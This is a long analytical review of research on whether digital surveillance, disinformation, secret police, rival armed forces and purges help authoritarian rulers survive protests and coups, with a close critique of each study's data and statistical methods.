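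Their explanation for the fall in sabotage is weaker. They argue that protesters avoided illegal acts to deny the government a pretext for violence, and they cite Solidarity's efforts to restrain its members. But the sabotage data end in 1979, a year before workers founded Solidarity. Earlier dissident groups may have shown similar restraint, or people may have been afraid to skip work while an informer was watching.

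### Do more repressive regimes last longer?

A government can have fewer protests without lasting any longer, because most protests do not threaten it. Frantz and colleagues report that the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. Of 91 autocracies between 2000 and 2017, roughly 40 percent fell, and those that survived had used considerably more digital repression on average. These figures are consistent with digital repression helping autocracies survive, but the survivors also had greater technical capacity, and a state that can run a national internet filter is probably competent in other ways that help a government survive.

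To separate these influences, Frantz and colleagues model the yearly risk of regime collapse, adjusting for capacity, online activity, national income, how long the regime has ruled, and whether a military officer or an established party leads it. The models in the appendix include 35 of the 41 collapses in their data.

In the pooled comparison, a one-unit rise in digital repression is associated with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third from the 3.8 percent baseline. This estimate is borderline significant in the preferred kernel model and not significant in the probit and linear models. The within-regime estimate is only −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4. A probit version of the within-regime comparison gives a positive estimate, but with a very large margin of error.

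The data do not show that a government's risk of collapse falls as its own digital repression score rises, as it should if censoring and monitoring more made the government safer. The pooled result may only reflect other traits of regimes that repress heavily online. But the within-regime test is weak because scores change little and collapses are rare. It can't rule out a reduction of about one percentage point, which would matter to a government whose yearly risk is below 4%.

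The pooled probit estimate is −0.169 with a standard error of 0.159. If the pattern held, it would take about 3.4 times as much data to make the estimate significant. With the same number of regimes, that means 58 years of observations instead of 17, and even a series from 2001 to 2025 would cover only 25. Frantz and colleagues suggest that doubling the sample would be enough because it would halve the standard error, but standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample cuts them by only about 29 percent.

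Two other variables in the same models, military and party rule, are more informative about regime insiders. In the pooled kernel model, the yearly risk of collapse is 3.2 percentage points higher under a high-ranking officer and 3.5 points lower under an established party. Both associations remain when the model compares each regime mainly with itself over time, and each is more than twice as large as the pooled estimate for a one-unit rise in digital repression. How the ruling group is organised therefore predicts survival better than how hard it represses online, although neither association proves a cause.

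The survival estimates provide almost no evidence about coups, which caused only about four of the 41 collapses. If heavy digital repression halved the risk of a regime-ending coup, and half of the regimes repressed heavily, about 1.3 of four coups would be expected in those regimes and 2.7 in the rest. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. The estimates mostly describe transitions to democracy, which made up 26 of the 35 collapses in the models. The other nine, including the 2008 coup in Guinea, led to a new autocracy or a failed state.

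### More arrests and fewer opinions

Digital repression could reduce protest by helping the police find organisers or by making other people keep quiet. Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studies the first of these in about 2,860 Chinese counties. He assumes that a dictator does not know which citizens hate him, because they hide it. The dictator therefore has to spend money on public goods for everyone, which wins over the moderates and leaves the radicals without followers. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

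China's Ministry of Public Security built such a system in stages under the name Golden Shield. The first stage joined population records to internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the police in his home county, who send officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had completed the first stage by 2005, and some 280 had not. Xu uses this gap for a difference-in-differences comparison:

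effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups as well as nationwide trends. It gives the right answer if spending in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as spending roughly did before 2006.

Xu estimates that between 1994 and 2007, counties with the completed system spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A model that adjusts for the previous year's spending gives 3.6 percent. Xu treats these figures as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which reweights the comparison counties to match earlier trends, gives 6.9 percent. The data include only two years after completion. Xu also identifies the early finishers from ministry awards for excellent work, and police bureaus that win awards may also be good at obtaining budgets.

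The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counts political prisoners from 2006 to 2017 using a database kept by a United States congressional commission. The cameras led to 0.095 more political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. Earlier political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, so the ministry is unlikely to have put the cameras where dissidents were. The increase amounts to only about 63 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though human rights groups surely miss many arrests.

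By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate them to the rest of the country.

Public goods moved in the opposite direction, as Xu predicted. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first stage. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and produced 4.7 percent less grain than the comparison implies they would have otherwise. The numbers of schoolchildren and welfare centres did not change. Xu does not measure protest, so his results show what local governments did with better information, but not whether that information made them safer.

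In cross-national data, Frantz and colleagues also find that torture and political killings rise when digital repression rises. This holds for every measure of violence they use, though the size of the effect varies widely. Past increases in digital repression predict later increases in violence, but past violence does not predict later digital repression. They cite Egypt, where the government began putting spyware on dissidents' phones in 2016 and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. They leave violence out of their main protest models because they regard it as one of the ways digital repression takes effect, so some of the fall in protest that they attribute to digital repression may be due to imprisonment and torture.

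The cleanest evidence on whether digital repression silences citizens comes from an experiment. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Karpa randomly assigned them to read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity, an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or neither. All then answered three sensitive questions, on whether it is justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. A harmless question about long working hours served as a check.

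The reminder raised the share of respondents who chose "prefer not to answer" on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of around 30 percent, and had no effect on the harmless question. Most of the increase came from the question about protest. The assurance of privacy had no effect, perhaps because people did not believe it. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence of the studies discussed here, although the effect is modest and comes from a single paragraph of text. Kazakhs already live with heavy surveillance, so the experiment measures only the added effect of one more reminder.

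The reminder worked mainly on people who follow foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa calls those who follow foreign media an informed elite who know which topics are dangerous. He also notes that the difference may instead arise because people who follow only domestic media refuse more often to begin with and so have less room to become more cautious.

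### From citizens to officers and ministers

Karpa's "elite" makes up about a third of his sample, which is too large a share to represent a ruling coalition. The closest to insiders in his survey are the 10.9 percent who work for a government organisation, though most of them are presumably teachers and clerks. He uses government employment only as a control variable. These employees number about 550, or some 180 in each experimental group, so the margin of error on a single question would be about nine points either way, far too wide to detect a three-point effect.

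Self-censorship is still the mechanism most likely to carry over. An officer who knows that the security service reads his messages has more to lose from a careless remark than someone filling in an online survey. If knowing the risks makes people more sensitive to surveillance, officers should react more strongly than the public. But officers in a closely watched army may have stopped voicing doubts long ago, in which case new technology would change little. They also have chances to talk unobserved that survey respondents lack, such as field exercises where they leave their phones behind. The models of coordination also imply that silence protects a ruler only while insiders think the regime is strong.

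Xu's mechanism applies partly to generals. The ruler knows who they are but not what they intend, and he could use surveillance to identify which of them to arrest. The other half of the theory fits badly, because a ruler keeps citizens quiet with hospitals and farm support for everyone but keeps generals loyal with individual posts and privileges. If better information led him to cut those rewards, as Chinese counties cut welfare, he would give loyal officers a reason to turn against him. The county police in Xu's study also had little to fear from the petitioners they stopped, whereas an agency that moves against a general has to consider how his troops will respond.

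Facial recognition seems even more specific to crowds. It helps police identify strangers at a demonstration, but a colonel seen at army headquarters raises no suspicion. Beraja and colleagues' finding therefore has little direct bearing on coup plots, unless the same cameras record who meets whom often enough to reveal unusual activity.

Surveillance encouraged open resistance in Poland, but it may encourage insiders to show loyalty. People in Upper Silesia feared that their neighbours would take them for informers, and open resistance was the best way to prove otherwise. A minister under surveillance fears that the ruler will take him for a plotter, so he has a strong reason to appear loyal. Anger could still matter, because being spied on humiliates a general too, but he can't express it by joining a march. The fall in sabotage is more relevant to insiders, because sabotage and conspiracy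 both depend on secrecy. However, skipping a Saturday shift is far less risky than plotting a coup, and what deters the first may not deter people who risk their lives for control of a state.

Xu suggests one indirect way that surveillance of citizens could lower the risk of a coup. If the police can arrest organisers before a protest begins, the ruler depends less on soldiers to suppress it, which gives the army less opportunity to take over. Xu's data support only the first step, that surveillance leads to more arrests. He proposes the rest as a subject for future research.

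## Has anyone measured its effect on elites or leader removal directly?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to relate digital surveillance to coup attempts, elite defections or purges. Studies of digital technology and autocratic survival mostly use other outcomes. Wilson's *Information and Revolution* (2017) studies the internet's effect on transitions between authoritarian and other regimes, and *Online government disinformation, censorship, and civil conflict in authoritarian regimes* (2025) deals with civil conflict. Schlumberger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that digital technology changes the composition of elites, but only one of the four papers on a 2026 conference panel about their ideas had elites in its title. A 2026 conference abstract claims, without describing a test, that digital surveillance lowers coup risk while worsening factional conflict.

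Two studies come closer to measuring this directly. One relates online disinformation to how long leaders stay in office. The other relates AI surveillance of the public to the unity of ruling parties and the size of ruling coalitions.

### Disinformation and how long leaders last

Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, criticize research on digital repression for concentrating on the public when insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. In data on 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014, they find that leaders are more likely to survive in office when their regimes use digital disinformation more actively. They suggest that disinformation helps rulers justify purges, silence rival elites and deter them from mobilizing.

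Leader survival is a better outcome to study than regime collapse because it includes coups like Tunisia's in 1987, which replaced only the president. But it also includes every other way of losing office, and disinformation could affect each differently. Suppose a ruler faces a yearly risk of removal of 2 percent from insiders, 2 percent from an uprising and 4 percent from everything else, such as elections. Now suppose disinformation halves the risk from an uprising but raises the risk from insiders to 2.5 percent, perhaps because ministers resent the lies he spreads about them. His total risk falls from 8 to 7.5 percent, and his expected time in office grows from 12.5 to 13.3 years. A study of leader survival would show that disinformation protected him, even though it made a coup more likely.

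Research on repression in general suggests that such opposite effects occur. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* quotes a study by Davenport, Rezaee Daryakenari and Wood of leaders in Africa and Latin America from 1990 to 2006. They argue that leaders become vulnerable to a coup when repression seems weaker than a challenge would normally call for, and to a revolution when it goes far beyond that level. Counting both as removal could therefore hide a real effect on coups.

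Coups were probably also a small part of what Yoo and Moon observed. At the 2011 to 2017 rate in the updated Powell and Thyne list, a 15-year period would contain about 39 coup attempts worldwide, 19 of them successful, and some would be in democracies. Yoo and Moon's sample has up to 1,215 country-years, so their result may depend mainly on leaders who left, or avoided leaving, in other ways.

It is unclear whether Yoo and Moon mean regime insiders when they write about elites. They introduce the problem with coups by members of the regime but then write of "opposition elites", who could be ministers who have turned against the ruler or leaders of opposition parties. Disinformation about an opposition candidate may help a ruler win an election without making any general more loyal. Their three explanations also predict different things: more purges, fewer attempts by elites to mobilize,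 and less open criticism from senior figures. Their abstract reports a result only for survival, which could rise for any of these reasons or because disinformation kept the public quiet.

Disinformation also differs from surveillance in that it does not help the ruler detect a conspiracy. It might discourage one by making him look popular, so that officers expect their colleagues to stay loyal. But officers and ministers often know how the state produces its propaganda, which should make them harder to fool than the public.

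The abstract describes the method only as "panel data analysis" and gives no estimator or effect size, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. The choice of estimator could matter a great deal, because in Frantz and colleagues' data the pooled estimate of digital repression's effect on regime collapse was about three times the within-regime estimate. If Yoo and Moon mainly compare different countries, their result might arise because capable governments are good at both propaganda and managing their elites.

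*Disinformation and Regime Survival* (2024) reports a similar pattern. It combines the Digital Society Project's scores for government disinformation with data on regime change in 148 countries from 2000 to 2022, and finds that disinformation helps authoritarian rulers stay in power. However, it measures the survival of regimes rather than of individual leaders. Insiders can replace a leader and keep the regime, so if disinformation protected rulers mainly from insiders, it should reduce leader removal more than regime collapse. Comparing the two studies' results would not be a fair test of this, because they cover different countries and years.

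### AI surveillance and ruling parties

In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) looks at elites more directly. Autocrats have traditionally relied on parties, elections and bureaucracies to detect disloyalty and learn what society wants. He argues that AI surveillance gives autocrats this information without those intermediaries, and that elites therefore lose bargaining power. He tests the argument on 65 authoritarian regimes in what he calls the Global South and East, from 2000 to 2023.

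Martínez Pérez finds that the adoption of AI surveillance is associated with greater elite cohesion, more personal rule and stronger local structures in the ruling party, as well as a smaller ruling coalition and fewer opposition seats in the legislature. He presented the paper in April 2026 and again in September, with a revised abstract that omits the result on local structures and adds that surveillance reduces elites' bargaining power. Neither abstract gives the size of any effect.

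Both sets of findings come from country-year data, and the April abstract specifies regressions with regime and year fixed effects. In its simplest form, such a regression is:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y might be the cohesion score of regime i in year t, A its AI surveillance, α the regime's fixed effect, γ the effect of whatever affects all regimes in the same year, and ε the unexplained variation. The estimate of interest, β, depends on whether a regime's cohesion rises when it adopts surveillance, relative to regimes whose surveillance did not change at that time.

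The fixed effects cannot control for other changes within a regime around the time of adoption. A ruler who is concentrating power might buy cameras, push out rivals and restrict the opposition all in the same year. The estimated effect of the cameras would then include the effects of everything else the ruler did. Martínez Pérez, in *Targeting Loyalty*, uses the same surveillance index for 65 authoritarian regimes over the same years and finds that AI surveillance also reduces universal welfare, increases clientelism and makes access to public goods depend more on politics. Surveillance may have all these effects, but a general tightening of control is also a plausible explanation when so many features of a regime change together.

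### What the surveillance index counts, and when

Martínez Pérez measures surveillance with the AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein compiled separately from his Digital Repression Index. Feldstein (2022), in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, explains that he first released it in 2019, using open sources, and updated it in 2022. It covers four types of system:

- facial recognition
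- "smart" or "safe" cities, which are urban networks of thousands of sensors that send live data to the authorities
- smart policing, which uses data to direct officers, investigate and predict crimes, and even inform sentences
- automated monitoring of social media

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, reports documented use of AI and big data surveillance in at least 97 of 179 countries. Facial recognition is the most widespread, in 78 countries, followed by smart policing in 69, smart or safe cities in 64 and social media monitoring in 38. The index leaves out surveillance in private spaces and automated border control, and does not distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses.

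None of the four categories is for spyware or phone interception, the tools a ruler would be most likely to use on a general. Martínez Pérez's result on coalition size could arise even if rulers didn't monitor insiders at all. If cameras make protests easier to control, a ruler may need fewer allies to suppress them and can stop rewarding the rest.

Adoption is also difficult to date with the index. Its sources run from 2012 to 2022, mostly from 2017 onwards, and Feldstein last updated it in March 2022. His description of the index does not give the year each country began using a system, which a study that follows regimes from 2000 to 2023 needs. Martínez Pérez does not explain in either of his abstracts how he assigned these years.

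One way to date adoption would be to use the earliest source that mentions a system. Suppose a government installed cameras in 2014 but journalists first reported them in 2018. The data would then show no surveillance from 2014 to 2017. If the cameras made the party more cohesive at once, the rise would appear to come before adoption, and the regression would understate their effect. This method could also overstate the effect. Journalists may look into a government's cameras because the ruler has begun to crack down on his rivals. The recorded adoption date would then coincide with the crackdown, and the cameras would appear to have caused it.

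Contracts offer better dates for surveillance systems. Martínez Pérez, in *Safe City, Silent Opposition*, uses public procurement data and government documents to study Russia's "Safe City" surveillance programme in 180 cities from 2011 to 2021, but he looks at protest and repression rather than elites. He expects a new system to bring more targeted repression and protesters to switch from mass gatherings to spontaneous acts of disruption. Once the system covers a city densely enough, he expects both opposition activity and repression to fall.

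### How experts score cohesion

The April abstract's measure of elite cohesion comes from V-Party, a survey of experts on political parties that uses V-Dem's methods. *Party Organizations Around the Globe* (Düpont, Kavasoglu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in January 2020, 665 experts rated parties that had won more than 5 percent of the vote in elections since 1970, usually with at least four experts per observation. The question on cohesion is "To what extent do the elites in this party display disagreement over party strategies?"

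The answers run from 0, where party elites disagree almost completely and many have left, to 4, where they show "virtually no visible disagreement". V-Dem's statistical model then turns the answers into a continuous score. The standard deviation is 1.22 among the party scores that Düpont and colleagues summarise, so a rise of 0.1 would be small and a rise of 1 would be large.

These scores come closer to measuring an elite split than anything in the digital repression indices, because the lowest level includes defections from the party. But they cover only party elites, and the people best placed to carry out a coup may be generals or intelligence officers with no role in the party. They also concern disagreement over strategy, and a minister may agree with every party policy and still want the ruler's job. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still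 rely on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey, however much AI surveillance lets the ruler see. Henchmen could do any of these things even if the party were united.

V-Party scores a party once per election, not once per year. If each of the 65 regimes held an election every five years, the period from 2000 to 2023 would yield about 310 scores, compared with 1,560 country-years. A researcher can repeat each score until the next election, but the repeats add no information about the elite. The scores that Düpont and colleagues describe also end in 2019, while most of the evidence in the surveillance index dates from 2017 or later, so many regimes may have only one scored election, or none, after they adopted AI surveillance. *Codebook Varieties of Party Identity and Organization (V-Party)* (Lindberg, Düpont and colleagues, 2022) documents a second version of the data from February 2022,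 which is too early to include elections in 2023. The September abstract does not name V-Party, so Martínez Pérez may have changed or extended his source.

The experts also rated elections in hindsight. Someone who scored a 2014 election in 2020 knew which politicians had since defected and might have remembered the party as more divided than it had looked. This could make the scores more accurate where a split later became public, but where surveillance kept a split hidden, the experts would have had no later evidence to correct their first impression.

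### Loyalty and fear

Even if it were perfectly dated and carefully scored, a rise in cohesion could mean either that elites had become more loyal or that they were hiding their opposition. Suppose 40 percent of a party's elites oppose the ruler and half of these opponents show it, so visible disagreement is 20 percent. If surveillance then frightens them and only one opponent in five still shows it, visible disagreement falls to 8 percent. It would also fall to 8 percent if the ruler won over most of his opponents, leaving 16 percent of the elite opposed, and half of those still showed it.

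An expert would see no difference between the two parties, but if a coup needed the support of 30 percent of the elite, only the frightened party would have enough potential supporters. The frightened opponents might never find one another, and then surveillance would still protect the ruler. If they did find one another, perhaps because he fell ill or the security service split, the party could go from near-unanimity to open revolt with little warning.

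Martínez Pérez's own argument suggests that surveillance makes elites afraid. The April abstract predicts that elites who know the ruler is watching them will hide what they really think ("preference falsification") and communicate less with one another. Karpa found a small version of this among informed citizens in Kazakhstan. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, which describes that research, explains the finding with a model by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, in which informed people stay silent because they know their views differ from the official account. Party elites are usually in the same position.

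The history of the V-Party scores also suggests caution. Düpont and colleagues attribute much of the worldwide decline in elite cohesion to the collapse of communist single-party regimes, which implies that those parties had scored high and still lost power. In recent years, parties in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair, have scored about the same on average as parties in democracies. The score alone therefore does not show whether dissent within a party is dangerous.

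However, Düpont and colleagues cite earlier research that links elite cohesion to the survival of autocracies. Unity based on fear may be part of the reason, since a plotter who sees no dissent has little hope of finding allies. Martínez Pérez's result is therefore compatible with a lower risk of coups, but it can't show whether surveillance removes the wish to overthrow the ruler or only the signs of it.

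Expulsions could also produce the rise in cohesion. If a ruler drives out his critics, the remaining elites will disagree less even if none of them has changed their mind. Departures count as a sign of division on the lowest step of the V-Party scale, but an expert who rates the party at the next election may see only the disciplined group that is left. The same expulsions would shrink the ruling coalition, so greater cohesion and a smaller coalition might both result from a purge, though they seem to be separate effects of surveillance.

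### Who is left outside a smaller coalition?

A smaller coalition could make a ruler safer because he can divide the same rewards among fewer people. If 20 insiders share 100 units of income equally, each receives 5. If the ruler drops ten of them, the other ten can receive 10 each and have more to lose from a failed coup. Fewer people also hold posts from which they could organize a coup.

But the ten who lost their places have a stronger motive to remove him. How dangerous they are depends on what they keep. A dismissed minister may have little beyond his contacts, while a general may still have the loyalty of his former troops. The remaining insiders can also see that the ruler now needs fewer of them, and some may act against him before he cuts the number again. Martínez Pérez's measures don't track people after they are excluded, so they can't show whether exclusion ended the threat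 from them or increased it.

More personal rule may also change how insiders try to remove a leader. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, a summary of recent research, reports that elites use insider coups when rule is not very personal. As power becomes concentrated in one person, replacing only the leader gets harder, and elites turn to coups that change the whole regime. When rule is most personal, even a coordinated coup is too risky, and rivals turn to assassination. The research covers personal rule in general, not surveillance. But if AI surveillance makes rule more personal, as Martínez Pérez finds, a fall in coup attempts could partly reflect a move to assassination, which needs fewer conspirators.

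## What do secret police, purges and rival forces show about controlling insiders?

Secret police watched officers and ministers long before spyware existed, and research on them is the closest available substitute for evidence on digital surveillance of insiders. It covers organised monitoring that reached into the army, and it relates the presence of secret police to coup attempts, an outcome missing from studies of digital tools. The evidence comes mostly from decades when coups were common enough for an effect to show up in the statistics. Rulers also used rival armed forces, purges and foreign patrons to guard against coups, and comparing these with secret police helps show whether monitoring has an effect of its own.

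### Fewer coup attempts under secret police

The main study, a doctoral thesis chapter, is Choulis (2021), *The Shield & Sword of the State?* It argues that secret police stop coups at the planning stage, whereas a presidential guard only makes a coup harder to carry out. In parts of the Red Army, one serviceman in three informed for the KGB. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had informants in the ministries, the army and its own ranks. In 1973, informants for the Greek junta's military police uncovered a plot by naval officers, and the police arrested the conspirators before they could act.

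Choulis compiled a list of secret police organisations from existing histories. To qualify, an organisation must target mainly political opponents, answer directly to the regime's leaders, keep its members and operations secret, specialise in political intelligence, and use violent methods such as torture. Of the 117 autocracies in his data, 55 had one for at least a year. He relates its presence in one year to Powell and Thyne's coup attempts in the next, from 1950 to 2010. An attempt took place in 270 of 4,412 country-years, or 6.1 percent. He uses a logit model:

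log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bS + other influences

Here p is the chance of a coup attempt in a given year, and S is 1 if the country had a secret police the year before and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of an attempt, and having a secret police multiplies those odds by e to the power b. Choulis finds that autocracies with a secret police had a yearly risk 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points lower than those without, depending on the control variables. This is a large difference, since the average risk is 6.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the smallest estimate runs from 0.5 to 4.8 points.

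The table shows how the estimate changes with the method. Country fixed effects restrict the comparison to different years in the same country.

| Model in Choulis's thesis | b (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last coup only | −0.84 (0.21) | 0.43 | 4,386 |
| Adding economy, military and instability | −0.85 (0.27) | 0.43 | 2,481 |
| Adding rival armed forces as well | −0.62 (0.25) | 0.54 | 2,016 |
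| Country fixed effects, time since last coup only | −0.67 (0.30) | 0.51 | 996 |
| Country fixed effects, adding income and growth | −0.71 (0.31) | 0.49 | 969 |
| Country fixed effects, adding military spending as well | −0.18 (0.46) | 0.83 | 420 |

Choulis writes that the effect persists throughout his robustness checks, but in the last row it is small and not statistically significant. The estimate there is consistent with anything from a two-thirds cut in the odds to a doubling. The effect may have shrunk because military spending matters or because more than half of the country-years dropped out. Choulis does not run the simpler model on the remaining 420 country-years to find out which.

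The fixed-effects rows are also not within-regime estimates, because one country can have several regimes. Many of the listed agencies lasted exactly as long as one ruler did, such as Chile's under Augusto Pinochet (1973 to 1990) and Uganda's under Idi Amin (1971 to 1979). In these cases, no statistical method can separate the agency's effect from the effects of everything else distinctive about the regime.

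The estimate holds up better in other checks. It stays negative when Choulis measures secret police two to 15 years earlier, and it is statistically significant in 13 of these 14 versions. It also holds when he accounts for military academies, which are associated with more coup attempts. He cites earlier research that attributes this association to the networks officers form at the academies, which fits the view of a coup as a coordination problem.

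The list may make secret police look more effective than they are, because historians are likely to record an agency that served a ruler for decades but may have overlooked one whose ruler fell to a coup within a year. Choulis acknowledges that he relied mainly on English-language sources and may have missed some agencies.

For the Middle East and North Africa, he can separate coups by junior officers from coups by the senior military leadership. Secret police are associated with fewer junior coups (−0.80, standard error 0.37) but have almost no association with senior ones (−0.03, standard error 0.49). The 537 country-years are too few to establish that the two effects differ. If they do, monitoring works less well against senior officers, whose coups are closest to an elite split, perhaps because generals have many innocent reasons to meet and may be on good terms with the security chief.

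Choulis finds no effect on whether an attempt succeeds. He reasons that a plot that gets as far as an overt move has already beaten the secret police. Capozza's argument about plotters' odds implies a higher success rate instead. Choulis's estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 25 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to show who is right.

### When do rulers create secret police?

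A simple comparison will make secret police look less effective than they are if rulers set them up just after a coup attempt, when another is likely, and more effective than they are if rulers set them up after subduing their generals.

*Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) studies when autocrats create secret police. It finds 31 such cases in 120 autocratic countries between 1951 and 2018. Because there are so few cases and dozens of possible explanations, it uses the LASSO, a method that shrinks every coefficient towards zero and drops the variables that add little to the prediction. The method drops both measures of domestic coup attempts, which are whether one happened recently and how long ago the last one was. It keeps successful coups in neighbouring countries, protest, organised movements against the system, national income and military spending.

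This counts against the idea that rulers create secret police in response to coups at home, but with only 31 cases, the method could miss a real effect. The evidence on neighbours' coups is also weak, because the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error.

The most important result for judging Choulis's finding comes from Mehrl and colleagues. They find that rulers who have concentrated more power in their own hands are more likely to create a secret police, and suggest that weakened elites are less able to resist. But weakened elites may also be less able to stage a coup, whether or not an agency is watching them. Choulis's estimate barely changes when he adds regime type to one of his models, but a label such as "personalist" or "military" gives little information about how much power a particular ruler had gathered by a particular year.

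Coups can also cause secret police agencies to close. In one of Choulis's models, coup attempts make a country less likely to have a secret police, and he attributes this to new governments abolishing the old government's agencies. A country that has just had a coup is then likely to have no secret police and a high risk of another coup, even if the agency never prevented any coups. Choulis adjusts for the time since the last coup, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all.

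He also estimates two linked equations, one for having a secret police and one for coup attempts. This method requires a variable that affects coup attempts only through its effect on having a secret police. He uses the time since the last coup, but his main models treat this as a direct influence on coup attempts. A second version adds whether a similar neighbouring regime created a secret police in the past five years. That is more plausible, but Mehrl and colleagues' count of neighbours' secret police dropped out of all their models. Neither version removes the doubt about which regimes get a secret police.

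### Rival armed forces

Counterbalancing, or setting up forces to rival the army, seems to work at a later stage, once a coup is under way. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have done this. Her data on security forces cover 110 countries over fifty years, and she drew on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*. She also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Rival forces worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the coup, and less by making it hard for separate forces to coordinate.

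But De Bruin does not find fewer coup attempts where there are more rival forces, and she finds more attempts when rulers create a new one. Choulis re-ran his models with her measures and got the same pattern. The number of rival forces made no significant difference to coup attempts (an estimate of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.11). Creating a new one had an estimate of 1.27 (0.48), which means the odds of an attempt were about 3.6 times as high. A country with a 5 percent risk would then have a risk of about 16 percent in such a year. This figure is rough because rulers created new forces in only 96 country-years, and the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.4 to 9. Secret police are still associated with fewer attempts in these models.

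Creating a new force can provoke a coup. Choulis attributes the 1966 overthrow of Ghana's President Kwame Nkrumah partly to his attempts to set up paramilitary units loyal to himself, which led officers to move against him first. However, rulers may also create new forces because they already fear a coup. Mehrl and colleagues cite several studies in which a higher coup risk leads rulers to build up paramilitaries or militias. In that case, some of the extra coup attempts that follow the creation of new forces would have happened anyway.

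Scholars disagree about how much rival forces protect against coups. Choulis cites three earlier studies in which rival forces reduce both the number of coup attempts and their chance of success. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, agrees with De Bruin's book and says his own research left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups".

A new surveillance agency could provoke officers just as a new presidential guard does, and the danger may be greatest while the ruler is still setting it up. Choulis's method would partly hide this because it uses the previous year's data on whether a country had a secret police. A coup attempt in the year a ruler founds one therefore counts as an attempt in a country without one, and his estimate covers agencies only after their founding year.

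### One agency or several?

In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens describes a "coercive dilemma" in which no way of organising the security agencies gives a ruler the best protection against both coups and popular unrest. Guarding against a coup requires several competing agencies, recruited from a narrow social group, so that no single chief can take over, whereas guarding against unrest requires one agency with informants throughout society. Greitens argues that rulers choose according to the threat that seems most serious when they take power. Competing agencies gather and share information badly, which makes them more violent because they can't tell whom to arrest.

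Choulis's yes-or-no measure gives Saddam Hussein's Iraq and East Germany the same score, although Greitens's examples show how much their security services differed. Iraq had several intelligence services and four separate military forces with no authority to coordinate them, while East Germany had the Stasi. If Greitens is right, the two systems should have offered very different protection against coups, and the average effect of secret police is a poor guide to what a particular agency would do.

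Competing agencies do not always protect the ruler either. Under President Park Chung-hee, South Korea had four such agencies, including the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) and an army security command. In October 1979, the head of the KCIA shot Park dead. Chun Doo-hwan, who ran military counter-intelligence, led the investigation. He arrested the army's chief of staff that December and soon took over the country. Greitens lists Chun's former agency as the lead agency of Chun's regime.

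Digital tools might ease the dilemma, because one system can read the messages of both citizens and officers without a separate network of informants for each. But a ruler who puts all surveillance in one system gives up the protection that rivalry between agencies was meant to provide.

### Purges as cause and consequence

A ruler can purge the insiders whom monitoring identifies as threats. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, argue that purges backfire because insiders who think they may be next have reason to strike first. They study 134 successful coups in autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and find that purges are associated with more coups. The estimate is small and just short of conventional statistical significance. It implies that one purge would raise a 4 percent yearly risk of a coup to about 5 percent. In a smaller sample that starts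 in the 1970s, with an adjustment for repression of the public, the estimate is four times as large and clearly significant.

These models compare purges and coups in the same year, so a purge by the victors after a coup can look like a cause of it. When Bove and Rivera use purges from one year earlier, the estimate falls by almost two thirds and is not significant. With purges from two or three years earlier, it is about half the original size and only weakly significant. Their measure, which comes from New York Times reports, also includes the jailing or execution of opponents outside the regime, so some of the association may reflect general political turmoil. The models also leave out failed coups, so they cannot show whether purges lead to more attempts or make attempts more likely to succeed.

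Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* argues that rulers carry out purges when elites temporarily cannot coordinate against them, often just after a successful or failed coup. Data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003 support the argument. Koga later developed it under the name Jun Sudduth in *Strategic logic of elite purges in dictatorships* (2016). On this account, a purge is a sign that the ruler feels safe enough to carry one out.

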